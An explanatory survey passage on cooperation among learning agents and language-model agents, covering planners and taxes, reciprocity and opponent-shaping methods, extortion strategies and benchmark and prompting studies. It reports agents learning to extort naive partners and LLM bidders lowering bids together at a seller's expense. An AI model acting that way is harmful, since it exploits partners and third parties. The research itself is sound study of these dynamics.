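Punishment can go wrong when agents earn an artificial bonus for it. Tang and colleagues used one method with such a bonus for comparison, and in the game Coins, both of its agents learned to punish every action and never learned to collect coins.

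### A planner that sets taxes and subsidies

An outside planner can supply the incentives if the agents have no reason to do so themselves. The cost to the planner, which game theorists study as K-implementation, varies widely between games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner must pay each agent slightly more than 1 for cooperating, or just over 2 in total, in every round. In the Stag Hunt, it need only promise slightly more than 1 to an agent that cooperates alone. This promise makes cooperating the dominant strategy, so both agents cooperate and the planner never has to pay.

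Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor trained such a planner in 2018. Like LIO, it accounted for how rewards and penalties would change what the agents learned next, but its objective was the group's welfare. It brought about cooperation in two-player matrix games where the agents would otherwise have defected. In some games cooperation continued after the researchers switched the planner off, but in others the planner had to keep intervening. The arithmetic above may explain the difference, because agents that have reached mutual cooperation in a Stag Hunt have no reason to defect, while those in a Prisoner's Dilemma gain by defecting once the rewards and penalties stop.

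The best-known design on a larger scale is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020). Agents with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income, all of which takes effort. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every tax period and divides the revenue equally among the agents. The agents learn to maximise their own welfare after tax, while the planner learns to maximise the product of equality and total production.

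The learned taxes scored 16% higher than the Saez tax, a leading formula from tax theory, on the product of equality and production. This advantage held even though agents learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. In experiments with human participants, the learned taxes did about as well as the Saez tax on the same measure.

In a later version, published in 2022, the researchers confirmed that the planner finds the best tax in simple economies where economic theory already provides the answer. The main technical problem they describe is that changing the taxes alters what the agents should learn, and the agents' new behaviour then alters which taxes are best. To keep training stable, they first let the agents learn without taxes and then introduced taxes gradually.

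Dividing tax revenue equally among the agents weakens the deterrent, because the taxpayer gets part of the tax back. In the two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors get back half of any tax on defection, so the tax has to exceed 2 instead of 1 to deter them. The share returned is smaller in larger groups. Unlike a tax on defection, an income tax discourages useful work, so the planner in *The AI Economist* has to balance equality against production.

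### Who pays, who enforces and what must be observed

The designs differ most in what happens to an agent that cooperates while its partner defects. In the running example, with agent 1 as the cooperator:

| Design | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Contract: a defector pays 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| DRIVE, after repeated defection | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fine of 1.1 that costs the punisher 1.1 | −1.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
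| Tax of 3 on defection, revenue shared equally | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

Under all four incentives, an agent that defects on a cooperator earns less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The contract, DRIVE and the tax also compensate the cooperator. The fine leaves the cooperator worse off than it would be with no incentive, and destroys more than half of the total payoff. This difference matters most when the incentive fails to deter defection, for example against a partner that has stopped learning.

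| Design | Who pays | Who enforces | What must be observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | The giver | Nobody | Who is in range |
| LIO | The agent that wants help, through a charge in its training | The training program | Others' actions, observations and rewards, and how they learn |
| DRIVE | The agent that is doing better | Each agent, on its own reward | Neighbours' reported rewards |
| Contract | Whoever the contract names | A binding mechanism | The states and actions that trigger payment |
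| Stakes in rewards | The agent whose reward others partly own | A binding mechanism | What each agent earns |
| Adaptive punishment | Both the punisher and the defector | A rule built into each agent | Others' actions and the punisher's own reward |
| Planner | Taxpayers or the planner | The planner | Incomes or actions |

A single designer who trains all the agents can meet the requirements in any row of this table. Separate owners have fewer options. Gifts need no enforcement, but selfish agents stop giving them. DRIVE and adaptive punishment require each owner to install a rule that the owner could profit from removing. Contracts, stakes and planners avoid that problem by relying on an outside authority, which must be able to verify what happened and collect payment from unwilling agents.

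## What keeps a cooperative agent from being exploited?

Where no outside authority can enforce an agreement, an agent has to protect itself through its own behaviour, and unconditional cooperation gives it no protection. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, paired an agent trained to cooperate unconditionally with a standard self-interested learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using the payoffs of the running example. By the end of training, the self-interested learner averaged 3.7 a round and the cooperator 0.7, less than the 1 it would have got from mutual defection. But their combined average of 4.4 was more than twice that of two self-interested learners.

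When a game is repeated, an agent can protect itself by making its cooperation depend on what its partner did before. The best-known strategy that does this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. A partner that defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating gains 1 in the round it defects and loses 3 in the next. A partner that always defects gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperating throughout is at least as good as either if the discount factor γ is 1/3 or more, so two tit-for-tat agents are then in a Nash equilibrium.

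### Defecting for a while

Morri and colleagues' method, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA), gives an agent a cooperative and a hostile policy and a rule for switching between them. The agent observes its partner's actions but never its rewards. It uses three components:

- A model of the partner, which predicts how the partner would respond to each action the agent might take.
- A Q-function, Q(a, b), which estimates the agent's own long-term reward when it takes action a and its partner takes action b. To guess what the partner gets, the agent swaps the two actions.
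- A running statistic that tracks how far the partner's behaviour falls short of cooperation.

The two policies maximise different combinations of the agent's own value and its guess at the partner's:

Q_C = Q(a, b) + αQ(b̂, a) and Q_D = Q(a, b) − αQ(b̂, a).

Here b̂ is the predicted response and α is the weight on the partner, which can differ between the two policies. If α = 1 and the prediction is correct, the cooperative policy maximises the total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the hostile policy maximises the agent's lead over its partner. The total reward and the lead are twice the common and opposed parts of the game described earlier, respectively.

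After each step, the agent updates the statistic G:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + δₜ),

where δₜ is the value the agent would expect if its partner followed the agent's own cooperative policy, minus the value it expects given what the partner did. Once G passes a threshold, the agent uses its hostile policy for K steps, resets G to zero and returns to cooperating.

In the running example, counting only immediate rewards, each defection on a cooperator adds 3 to G. With a threshold of 6, the third defection triggers the switch. The partner gains a total of 3 from those defections and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so K = 2 is enough to leave it worse off for defecting. But a partner that never learns keeps defecting, and the agent then averages only 0.4 a round, less than if it always defected. A longer punishment protects the agent better but makes each false alarm more harmful.

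The table shows the total reward per round when an RQA agent with switching played against PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Morri and colleagues either trained the RQA agent's two policies beforehand and froze them, or had the agent learn both while playing. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each agent names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the agent that named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less.

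| Game | Highest possible | Two PPO agents | Frozen RQA agent and PPO | Learning RQA agent and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

By the end of training, the RQA agent used its cooperative policy almost all the time. The threat of switching away from it was enough because the PPO agent had learned that defecting would lower its reward. Morri and colleagues chose PPO because it had cooperated least with copies of itself, which makes it hard to teach to cooperate. But PPO was not trained to look for weaknesses in the switching rule, so it is not the hardest test of whether RQA can resist exploitation.

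### When punishment gets in the way

The results were different in CleanUp-Lite, a two-agent version of Clean Up on a four-by-five grid. Its agents can also freeze each other for five rounds.

| Pair | Total reward | Apples PPO picked | Dirt PPO cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two PPO agents | 14 ± 5 | 40 | 160 |
| Unconditional RQA cooperator and PPO | 18 ± 5 | 100 | 160 |
| Switching RQA agent and PPO | 16 ± 2 | 80 | 189 |

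Unconditional cooperation had the higher mean, although the spreads overlap and each figure comes from only five runs. Morri and colleagues say this is because the game depends more on coordination than on resisting exploitation. The highest total may require one agent to clean while the other harvests, and a frozen partner can do neither. The switching agent tried to freeze its partner about 60,000 times during training, compared with 31,000 for the unconditional cooperator.

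Switching did get PPO to clean more. The totals also don't show how the two agents divided the reward. PPO picked the most apples when its partner cooperated unconditionally, so the cooperator may have raised the total partly by letting PPO take more of the reward. RQA's estimate of the partner's reward may be another difficulty, because the formula as written swaps the agents' actions but not their positions. This makes the estimate less reliable on a grid than in a matrix game.

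RQA works only with two players. With one partner, the agent always knows who defected and who its punishment will affect. In a group, an agent that stops cleaning the river to punish one free-rider also harms everyone else who eats the apples.

### Tit-for-tat without a "defect" button

RQA's switching rule simplifies an earlier one by Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Tit-for-tat has to recognise defection, which is easy in a matrix game but not in a game where agents move around and no single action means "defect". Their agent, amTFT, judges an action by how much the partner gains from it:

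1. Before the game, the program trains one pair of policies on the sum of both agents' rewards and another pair on each agent's own reward.
2. During the game, the agent compares the partner's action with what the cooperative policy would have done. If they differ, it simulates the game from each action, assuming that both agents cooperate afterwards. The difference in the partner's reward is a debit.
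3. When the debits add up to more than a threshold, the agent plays its selfish policy. It uses further simulations to choose a period long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained.
4. The agent then cooperates again.

Lerer and Peysakhovich compared amTFT with three other strategies in the Coins game. One of these, Grim, cooperates until its partner takes an action the cooperative policy would not have taken, then plays selfishly from then on.

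| Strategy | Reward with a copy of itself | Change in own reward against a selfish partner, compared with playing selfishly | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of playing selfishly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only amTFT gave its partner a reason to cooperate. Grim did no better than a selfish agent, even with a copy of itself, because it treated harmless differences in movement as defection. Results were similar in a version of Pong where the scorer gets 1 point and the other player loses 2. In that game, amTFT lost only 1 point by facing a selfish partner, while the unconditional cooperator lost 18.

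The researchers also froze amTFT in Coins and trained a new selfish agent against it. This agent learned to cooperate, while one trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. They tried to repeat the test in Pong, but training was too unstable.

Unlike RQA, amTFT requires access to the partner's rewards and a way to simulate the game. These make it possible to distinguish a clumsy partner from a greedy one, because a mistake that hurts the agent without helping the partner creates no debit. RQA responds to the agent's own loss, so it would count the same mistake against the partner. Lerer and Peysakhovich also assume that all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the total reward in the same way. Clean Up violates this assumption, since agents may disagree about who should clean.

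Jacq and colleagues (2020) sought "foolproof" cooperative strategies, which a selfish agent cannot profitably exploit. According to Morri and colleagues, the agents see one another's actions and rewards and use a jointly learned Q-function to judge how cooperative each one is. The method mostly prevented exploitation by a standard learner, but it produced cooperation only when several agents in the same game used it. Safety from exploitation is a weak achievement on its own, since an agent that always defects has it too, and getting a selfish partner to cooperate is harder.

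### Reputation among many agents

In a large group, an agent may need to know how a partner has treated others. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents learn how to rate one another instead of giving them a fixed rule. They placed 400 agents on a grid, where each plays a two-player game with its four neighbours. Each agent has one policy for cooperating or defecting and another for rating its neighbours between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation P is a running average of the ratings it receives, and it scales part of the agent's training reward:

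r′ = βr + (1 − β)Pr.

With β = 0.5, for example, a defector with a reputation of 0 counts only half of its reward. The rating policy learns from how its ratings change the neighbours' later behaviour and, through that behaviour, the rater's own reward. It also receives a penalty for disagreeing with other raters. A small penalty worked best, because agents cooperated less when agreement carried too much weight.

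The researchers set the reward for mutual cooperation to 1 and for mutual defection to 0, and varied how much an agent gained by defecting. The table shows how often agents cooperated after training.

| What agents use | Defecting gains 0.1 | Defecting gains 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' past actions | 0% | 0% |
| Reputations, as information only | 95% | 0% |
| Reputations that also change rewards | 100% | 98% |

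Information alone was enough for cooperation when the temptation to defect was small. In the harder game, cooperation depended on the changed reward, and an owner could remove that change by training its agent on the original reward. The second row shows what happens if every owner does this. The running example is a harder dilemma than either game in the table, because defecting gains 0.5 on the same scale.

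All 400 agents used the method and trained together. They learned to give defectors ratings close to 0, and cooperators survived in clusters that slowly spread. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if an agent trained elsewhere joined the grid, or if some agents learned to give false ratings.

### Taking a partner's learning into account

The methods described so far respond to what a partner has done. In opponent shaping, an agent also considers how its behaviour will change what the partner learns. LIO, described earlier, does this by giving the partner rewards, while opponent shaping uses only the agent's ordinary actions. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with an algorithm called LOLA.

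Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An ordinary or "naive" learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁, as if θ₂ were fixed. LOLA assumes that the partner is about to take a naive learning step of size η, and maximises the return after that step. This adds a second term to the update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇_θ₁V₁ + δη(∇_θ₂V₁)ᵀ∇_θ₁∇_θ₂V₂,

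where δ is the agent's own step size. The factor ∇_θ₂V₁ is how changes in the partner's policy affect the agent's return. The mixed derivative ∇_θ₁∇_θ₂V₂ is how the agent's policy changes the direction in which the partner learns.

In a single round of the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, defecting gains the partner 1 whatever the agent does. The mixed derivative is therefore zero, so the agent cannot change what its partner learns, and LOLA learns to defect like any other method.

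Repetition changes this. Suppose the partner cooperates in a fraction y of rounds. The agent cooperates with probability p after its partner has cooperated and with probability q after it has defected. Over many rounds, the agent cooperates at a rate of x = q + (p − q)y, and the average rewards are

V₁ = 1 − x + 3y and V₂ = 1 − y + 3x.

The partner gains by cooperating more often if 3(p − q) > 1, that is, if the agent's response differs by more than 1/3. LOLA changes p and q in proportion to

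- −y + 3η(3 − (p − q)) for p
- −(1 − y) − 3η(3 − (p − q)) for q.

A naive learner's update uses only the first part of each expression. That part is negative or zero in both, so the learner drifts towards constant defection. The second part raises p and lowers q. With η = 0.2, the two parts together raise p and lower q whatever the partner's rate of cooperation. The agent therefore learns tit-for-tat, cooperating after its partner cooperates and defecting after its partner defects.

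Foerster and colleagues found the same behaviour in their experiments. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection −2. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when each agent had to estimate its partner's policy from behaviour instead of reading its parameters.

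LOLA assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt. Later algorithms try to correct this. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA makes the agents' assumptions about each other consistent, and Stable Opponent Shaping combines LOLA with a more stable rule that has stronger convergence guarantees.

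### The same ability can extort

An agent that can teach its partner to cooperate doesn't have to cooperate as much itself. The table uses the formulas above and assumes that the partner learns its best reply.

| Agent's policy | p | q | Partner's best reply | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | Defect | 0 | 4 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | Defect | 1 | 1 |
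| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Extortion | 0.4 | 0 | Cooperate | 3.6 | 1.2 |

The extorting agent rewards cooperation just often enough to make it worthwhile. Its partner cooperates in every round and gets 1.2, barely more than it would get from mutual defection. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that learning-aware agents learn on their own to extort naive learners. They also showed that two LOLA agents cooperate if they look ahead only a few learning steps, because each agent's model of its partner stays close to the real one. If they look ahead many steps, each plans for a naive learner that no longer resembles its real partner, so they try to extort each other and both do badly. When the researchers froze a policy trained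 with 20 steps of look-ahead and paired it with a new naive learner, it extorted that learner.

In the most recent method, from *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a trained neural network called DUOS serves as the learning rule. DUOS uses the record of each match to update the agent's policy for the next one. It needs only the agent's own experience and payoffs, whereas LOLA in its basic form needs the partner's parameters.

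When DUOS played a naive learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. DUOS therefore led its partner into cooperating by the way it changed its policy from match to match, not by its final policy alone.

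### How extortion can turn into cooperation

If two agents both play the extortion policy in the table, they eventually stop cooperating and each gets 1. But either agent could get 1.2 by cooperating in every round, because the other's policy still rewards cooperation. Further learning therefore pushes both towards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues observed this when they trained agents against naive learners and then paired them with each other.

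Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with one another in groups that also contained naive learners, but kept defecting against one another in groups without them. Agents learn from naive partners that their own behaviour can change a partner's, and the presence of other learning-aware agents makes one-sided extortion unprofitable.

Meulemans and colleagues' algorithm, COALA-PG, gives an agent a memory that covers many episodes, so it can observe its partners' learning without access to their parameters. In CleanUp-Lite, COALA-PG agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and to freeze them less often. With one another, COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with competing methods. Naive partners also earned more with COALA-PG agents than with agents trained by those methods, so an agent can gain from being shaped even when it does most of the cleaning.

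Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, reached cooperation with a simpler design. Their agents played 100-round games, half against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. The agents weren't told who their partner was, so they had to work out what they were facing from the first rounds and adapt within the game. A partner could exploit this adaptation to extort them. When two such agents trained together, each was under pressure to extort the other, and they learned to cooperate.

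Removing either condition led to mutual defection, whether agents trained only with another learner or were told at the start which partner they had. Baker's experiments with random social preferences, described earlier, also produced reciprocity only when agents were unsure about one another. But Weis and colleagues tested only the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is unclear whether varied partners are enough in a game like Clean Up.

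DUOS also trained with a mixture of partners: 40% copies of itself, 40% naive learners, and 20% agents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. In the last rounds against a copy, both agents cooperated 99.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence for cooperation out of self-interest than it seems, because when copies played each other in training, Lee and colleagues gave both the average of their rewards, which is the same as full sharing.

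Opponent shaping can also work with more than two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a method that adds a term to the agent's learning signal for each action. The term multiplies how well past actions have turned out for the agent by how good the current action is for each of the others. The agent learns to help the others when things have gone well for it and to hurt them when they have not. Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out of their comparison because their implementation did not reproduce its published results.

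### Why partners from the same training run prove little

A high score among agents that trained together cannot show whether they would resist exploitation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two unconditional cooperators earn 3 each, and so do two tit-for-tat agents, but only the tit-for-tat agents would stop cooperating with a defector. In Morri and colleagues' experiments, unconditional cooperators reached the best possible total with copies of themselves but earned 0.7 against PPO.

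Agents that train together can also come to depend on one another's habits. *Melting Pot 2.0* warns that apparent progress may reflect agents "becoming increasingly overfit to one another's behavior". Du and colleagues write that an agent has to cooperate with like-minded strangers while resisting those who try to exploit it, which requires training with a wide range of partners.

The Melting Pot suite tests this directly. Agents first train in an environment, with no limit on how much. They are then tested in the same environment with a background population, a set of bots they did not encounter in training. The agents under test, called the focal population, are scored by their average return. They are residents when they are in the majority and visitors when they join a group of bots. The original suite had about 85 test scenarios, and the current one has more than 250. The designers trained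 the bots with reinforcement learning too, to create them quickly.

Twenty-three teams entered a contest based on the suite, and the final round used 51 scenarios they had not seen. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 26 submissions, which averaged about 1.2 on a scale where 1 matches the best of the earlier baseline agents. The winning policy, however, was written by hand for the particular environments.

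The contest organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues used seven of these labels to estimate how likely each entry was to have each ability, and its base chance of doing well when the ability was not needed. The highest-scoring entries had the highest base chances, while some lower-scoring ones did better on reciprocity and following conventions. The researchers conclude that leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no benefit.

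The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Tešić and colleagues' model multiplies seven factors for each scenario and uses the base chance for every ability the scenario doesn't require. Because most scenarios require few of the abilities, an entry with high scores overall will almost automatically get a high base chance. They also acknowledge that some labels appeared in very few scenarios.

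Another problem is that the scoring counts only the return of the agents under test, so an entry could do well by exploiting the bots. To identify agents that cooperate and also resist exploitation, a test would need to report their partners' returns too.

Lee and colleagues' tournament between shaping methods shows how much the training population can matter. In Chicken, two earlier methods, M-FOS and SHAPER, almost always drove straight on, which works only if the partner swerves. They had trained only against naive learners, which can be taught to give way. DUOS didn't give way, so their games against it mostly ended in crashes, the worst outcome for both players. M-FOS and SHAPER also had the two lowest scores when each method played a copy of itself.

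In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS had the highest average score even though it earned less than its partner in six of its eight pairings. An agent that never lets a partner outscore it can miss most of the gains from cooperation. Losing a little to some partners may be reasonable if it allows the agent to cooperate with others. amTFT similarly tolerates a small loss to a defector before it retaliates.

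The most demanding test is a partner trained to exploit the agent. Baker's agents retaliated against partners that always defected, but such partners are the easiest exploiters to recognise. Lee and colleagues trained six exploiters in turn against DUOS and added each to the population DUOS learned from. The exploiters had access to DUOS's current policy and could choose their own after each of its updates. In matching pennies, this training reduced DUOS's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144. That game is zero-sum, so the result shows that DUOS became harder to beat, but not how well it would protect itself while cooperating.

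## Which designs work when the agents are language models?

Most agents in earlier sections began training with no knowledge of their game, and a new incentive changed their behaviour only after many more episodes. A language model starts with habits from its earlier training, and it can read the rules in its prompt. A contract described in the prompt can therefore change the model's next move without retraining.

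Prompting studies keep the model fixed and vary the rules, instructions or partners, while training studies update the model on the rewards it earns. A fixed model that cooperates under some rule might stop cooperating after further training, so the two kinds of evidence should be considered separately.

### Four mechanisms in one test

The main comparison of designs is a prompting study, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It tested six agents in four social dilemmas, first unchanged and then with each of four mechanisms. A mechanism here is an addition to the rules that leaves every original action available and brings in no outside reward. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning.

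The games were a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma, and a Trust Game, in which one player chooses how much to invest with another, who then decides whether to share the proceeds. The prompts left out the games' names, gave the actions neutral labels, and told each agent to maximise its own total points.

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with a chance of 80% after each round. They see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
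- **Reputation:** Partners change every round, and each agent sees its new partner's recent record. A fuller version adds the records of that partner's earlier partners, which can show whether a past defection was a punishment.
- **Mediation:** Each player may hand its move to a mediator with a public plan. The mediator counts how many players have delegated and plays the same action for all of them.
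- **Contracts:** Players can agree to pay one another for particular actions, as the reinforcement learners described earlier did.

The agents wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, and then voted on which proposal to use.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, a good mediator cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. The table gives the rewards of agent 1 (rows) and agent 2 (columns).

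| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Delegate | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse than the other two actions, and it is better than both when the partner delegates. The agents don't transfer rewards to each other, so they don't need a common currency, but they have to trust the mediator to follow its plan. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner defects gets 1 whether it defects or delegates.

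Tewolde and colleagues prove that, for any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, contracts, mediation, repetition and the fuller version of reputation each allow a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the same payoffs. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if that chance is at least one half. When histories are cut to a few rounds, as in the experiments, the proof guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, which can rely on threats that a player would not want to carry out.

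The theorem shows that cooperation is possible under each mechanism, but agents may not reach it because universal defection is still an equilibrium.

### Contracts and mediation came out ahead

The researchers ran every possible combination of agents three times, except under reputation, where partners changed from round to round. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The columns for single games show the study's payoffs converted to this scale.

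| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
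| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the unchanged games, every agent except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, with or without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, which hurt its average score (−0.13).

Cooperation fell sharply when partners varied. Under reputation, agents defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, which matches the theory if that partner had no good reason to defect. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. The fuller records, which the proof relies on, reduced cooperation further. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories badly, and that a few defectors can disrupt cooperation among many agents when partners rotate.

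The ranking of the mechanisms depends on the game. In the Trust Game, repetition beat both contracts and mediation. In the public goods game, contracts scored nearly twice as high as mediation, partly because the agents proposed more flawed mediators there. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available. In a Stag Hunt run as a check, the average payoff was 4.96 out of 5 with reputation and 4.33 with contracts. Reputation thus seems to help agents coordinate on a good equilibrium more than it helps them resist a temptation to defect.

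Contracts produced high totals but unequal shares. The Gemini version without reasoning scored 1.14, more than an agent gets under full cooperation, because other agents made payments to it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes, although its results varied widely. An agent can therefore lose by signing a bad contract as well as by cooperating with a defector.

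### When users copy the agents that earn most

The last column of the table comes from a simulation of 1,000 steps in which agents that earned more than average became more common. Without a mechanism, this selection removed the little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it raised cooperation almost to the maximum, because agents that used the mechanism badly earned less and became less common. The method needs a payoff for each pairing of agents, so the researchers could not apply it to reputation. It also selects only among six existing agents, none of which had been trained to find loopholes in contracts.

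Selection had the opposite effect in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Three language models wrote strategies in words and then turned them into programs, half of them with instructions to favour the group and half with instructions to be selfish. Simulated users then copied the combinations of model and attitude that earned the most. On a scale where 100% is the highest possible total reward, the results were:

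| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk (a threshold of contributors averts a disaster) | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, each contribution of 1 is doubled and split equally among the group, so a contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. The games lasted 20 rounds, but the programs received only the number of players who had cooperated, so they could not single out a defector. In *CoopEval*, the mechanisms that survived selection imposed a direct consequence on defectors in groups of two or three.

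### Cooperation that the prompt supplies

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) report that copies of Gemini Pro cooperated without contracts or mediators in two games. One was a Cournot game, in which the players' combined quantity sets the price. In the other, agents bid for a resource, and each pays its bid and receives a share proportional to it.

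Suppose the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents. In the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and get a net payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource, but its net payoff rises to 0.9. Each agent is still tempted to bid more, since bidding 0.35 against a bid of 0.1 would earn it about 1.21.

The agents' behaviour depended on the prompt. Agents prompted to maximise only their reward for the current round moved to the Nash equilibrium. Those prompted to maximise their total over several rounds changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on their first moves. Agents cooperated near the joint maximum when given a longer prompt, which explained that lower bids benefit everyone and advised them to signal with a low bid, match a partner that did the same, and punish one that exploited them. The experiment therefore shows that the model can carry out a reciprocal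 strategy, but the researchers had written most of it into the prompt. In larger groups, agents that saw only the total of all bids did not get close to the joint maximum.

This cooperation also harms the seller, who is not a player in the game. When two agents lower their bids from 0.5 to 0.1, they still split the resource equally, and their entire gain comes from the seller, whose revenue falls from 1 to 0.2.

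Models can also cooperate by default, largely regardless of incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to build a shared pool of 120. If the pool fell short, everyone lost their remaining units with a known probability. At a risk of 10%, players who all contribute nothing keep 36 units each on average, while players who reach the target in equal shares keep 20. Contributing benefits the group only when the risk is above 50%.

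Four of the five models tested contributed about an equal share at every positive risk level, and four contributed even when there was no risk. The standard prompt called the pool a "climate account" and gave the player no goal. Neutral wording changed contributions little. Telling agents that only their own payoff mattered reduced contributions at zero risk for most models. Under that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

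Such habits can be exploited, because the player that contributes least in any one group earns most. No model settled on contributing nothing, even when its scripted partners never contributed and the target was out of reach. When Huynh and colleagues simulated selection in a population of six agents, the model that contributed least won. In larger populations randomly mixed into groups of six, a model that gave exactly its equal share did best at moderate and high risk, because free riders often ended up in groups that failed.

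### More memory, less forgiveness

In theory, a longer record makes it easier to reward cooperation and punish defection. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Memory Curse* with seven open models, each playing copies of itself for up to 500 rounds. The prompts instructed agents to seek long-term reward and gave the probability of another round as 99%. Agents saw between 0 and 80 past rounds.

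Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when given two past rounds and 21% when given 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in that game with both history lengths, but its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 75% to 4%. Liu and colleagues classify the other ten combinations as immune, with cooperation of at least 95%.

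To separate the effect of the record's length from that of its content, the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the Trust Game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the length of the prompt was not the main cause of the drop. But the test doesn't show that the agents had been reasoning badly. Their real records contained defections, which an agent should take into account to avoid exploitation.

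Forgiveness can put an agent at a disadvantage when its partner has a longer memory. When one copy of Llama 4 Scout saw two rounds of history and the other saw 80, the copy with the longer memory cooperated 28 percentage points less often. The other copy kept trying to restore cooperation and was worse off as a result.

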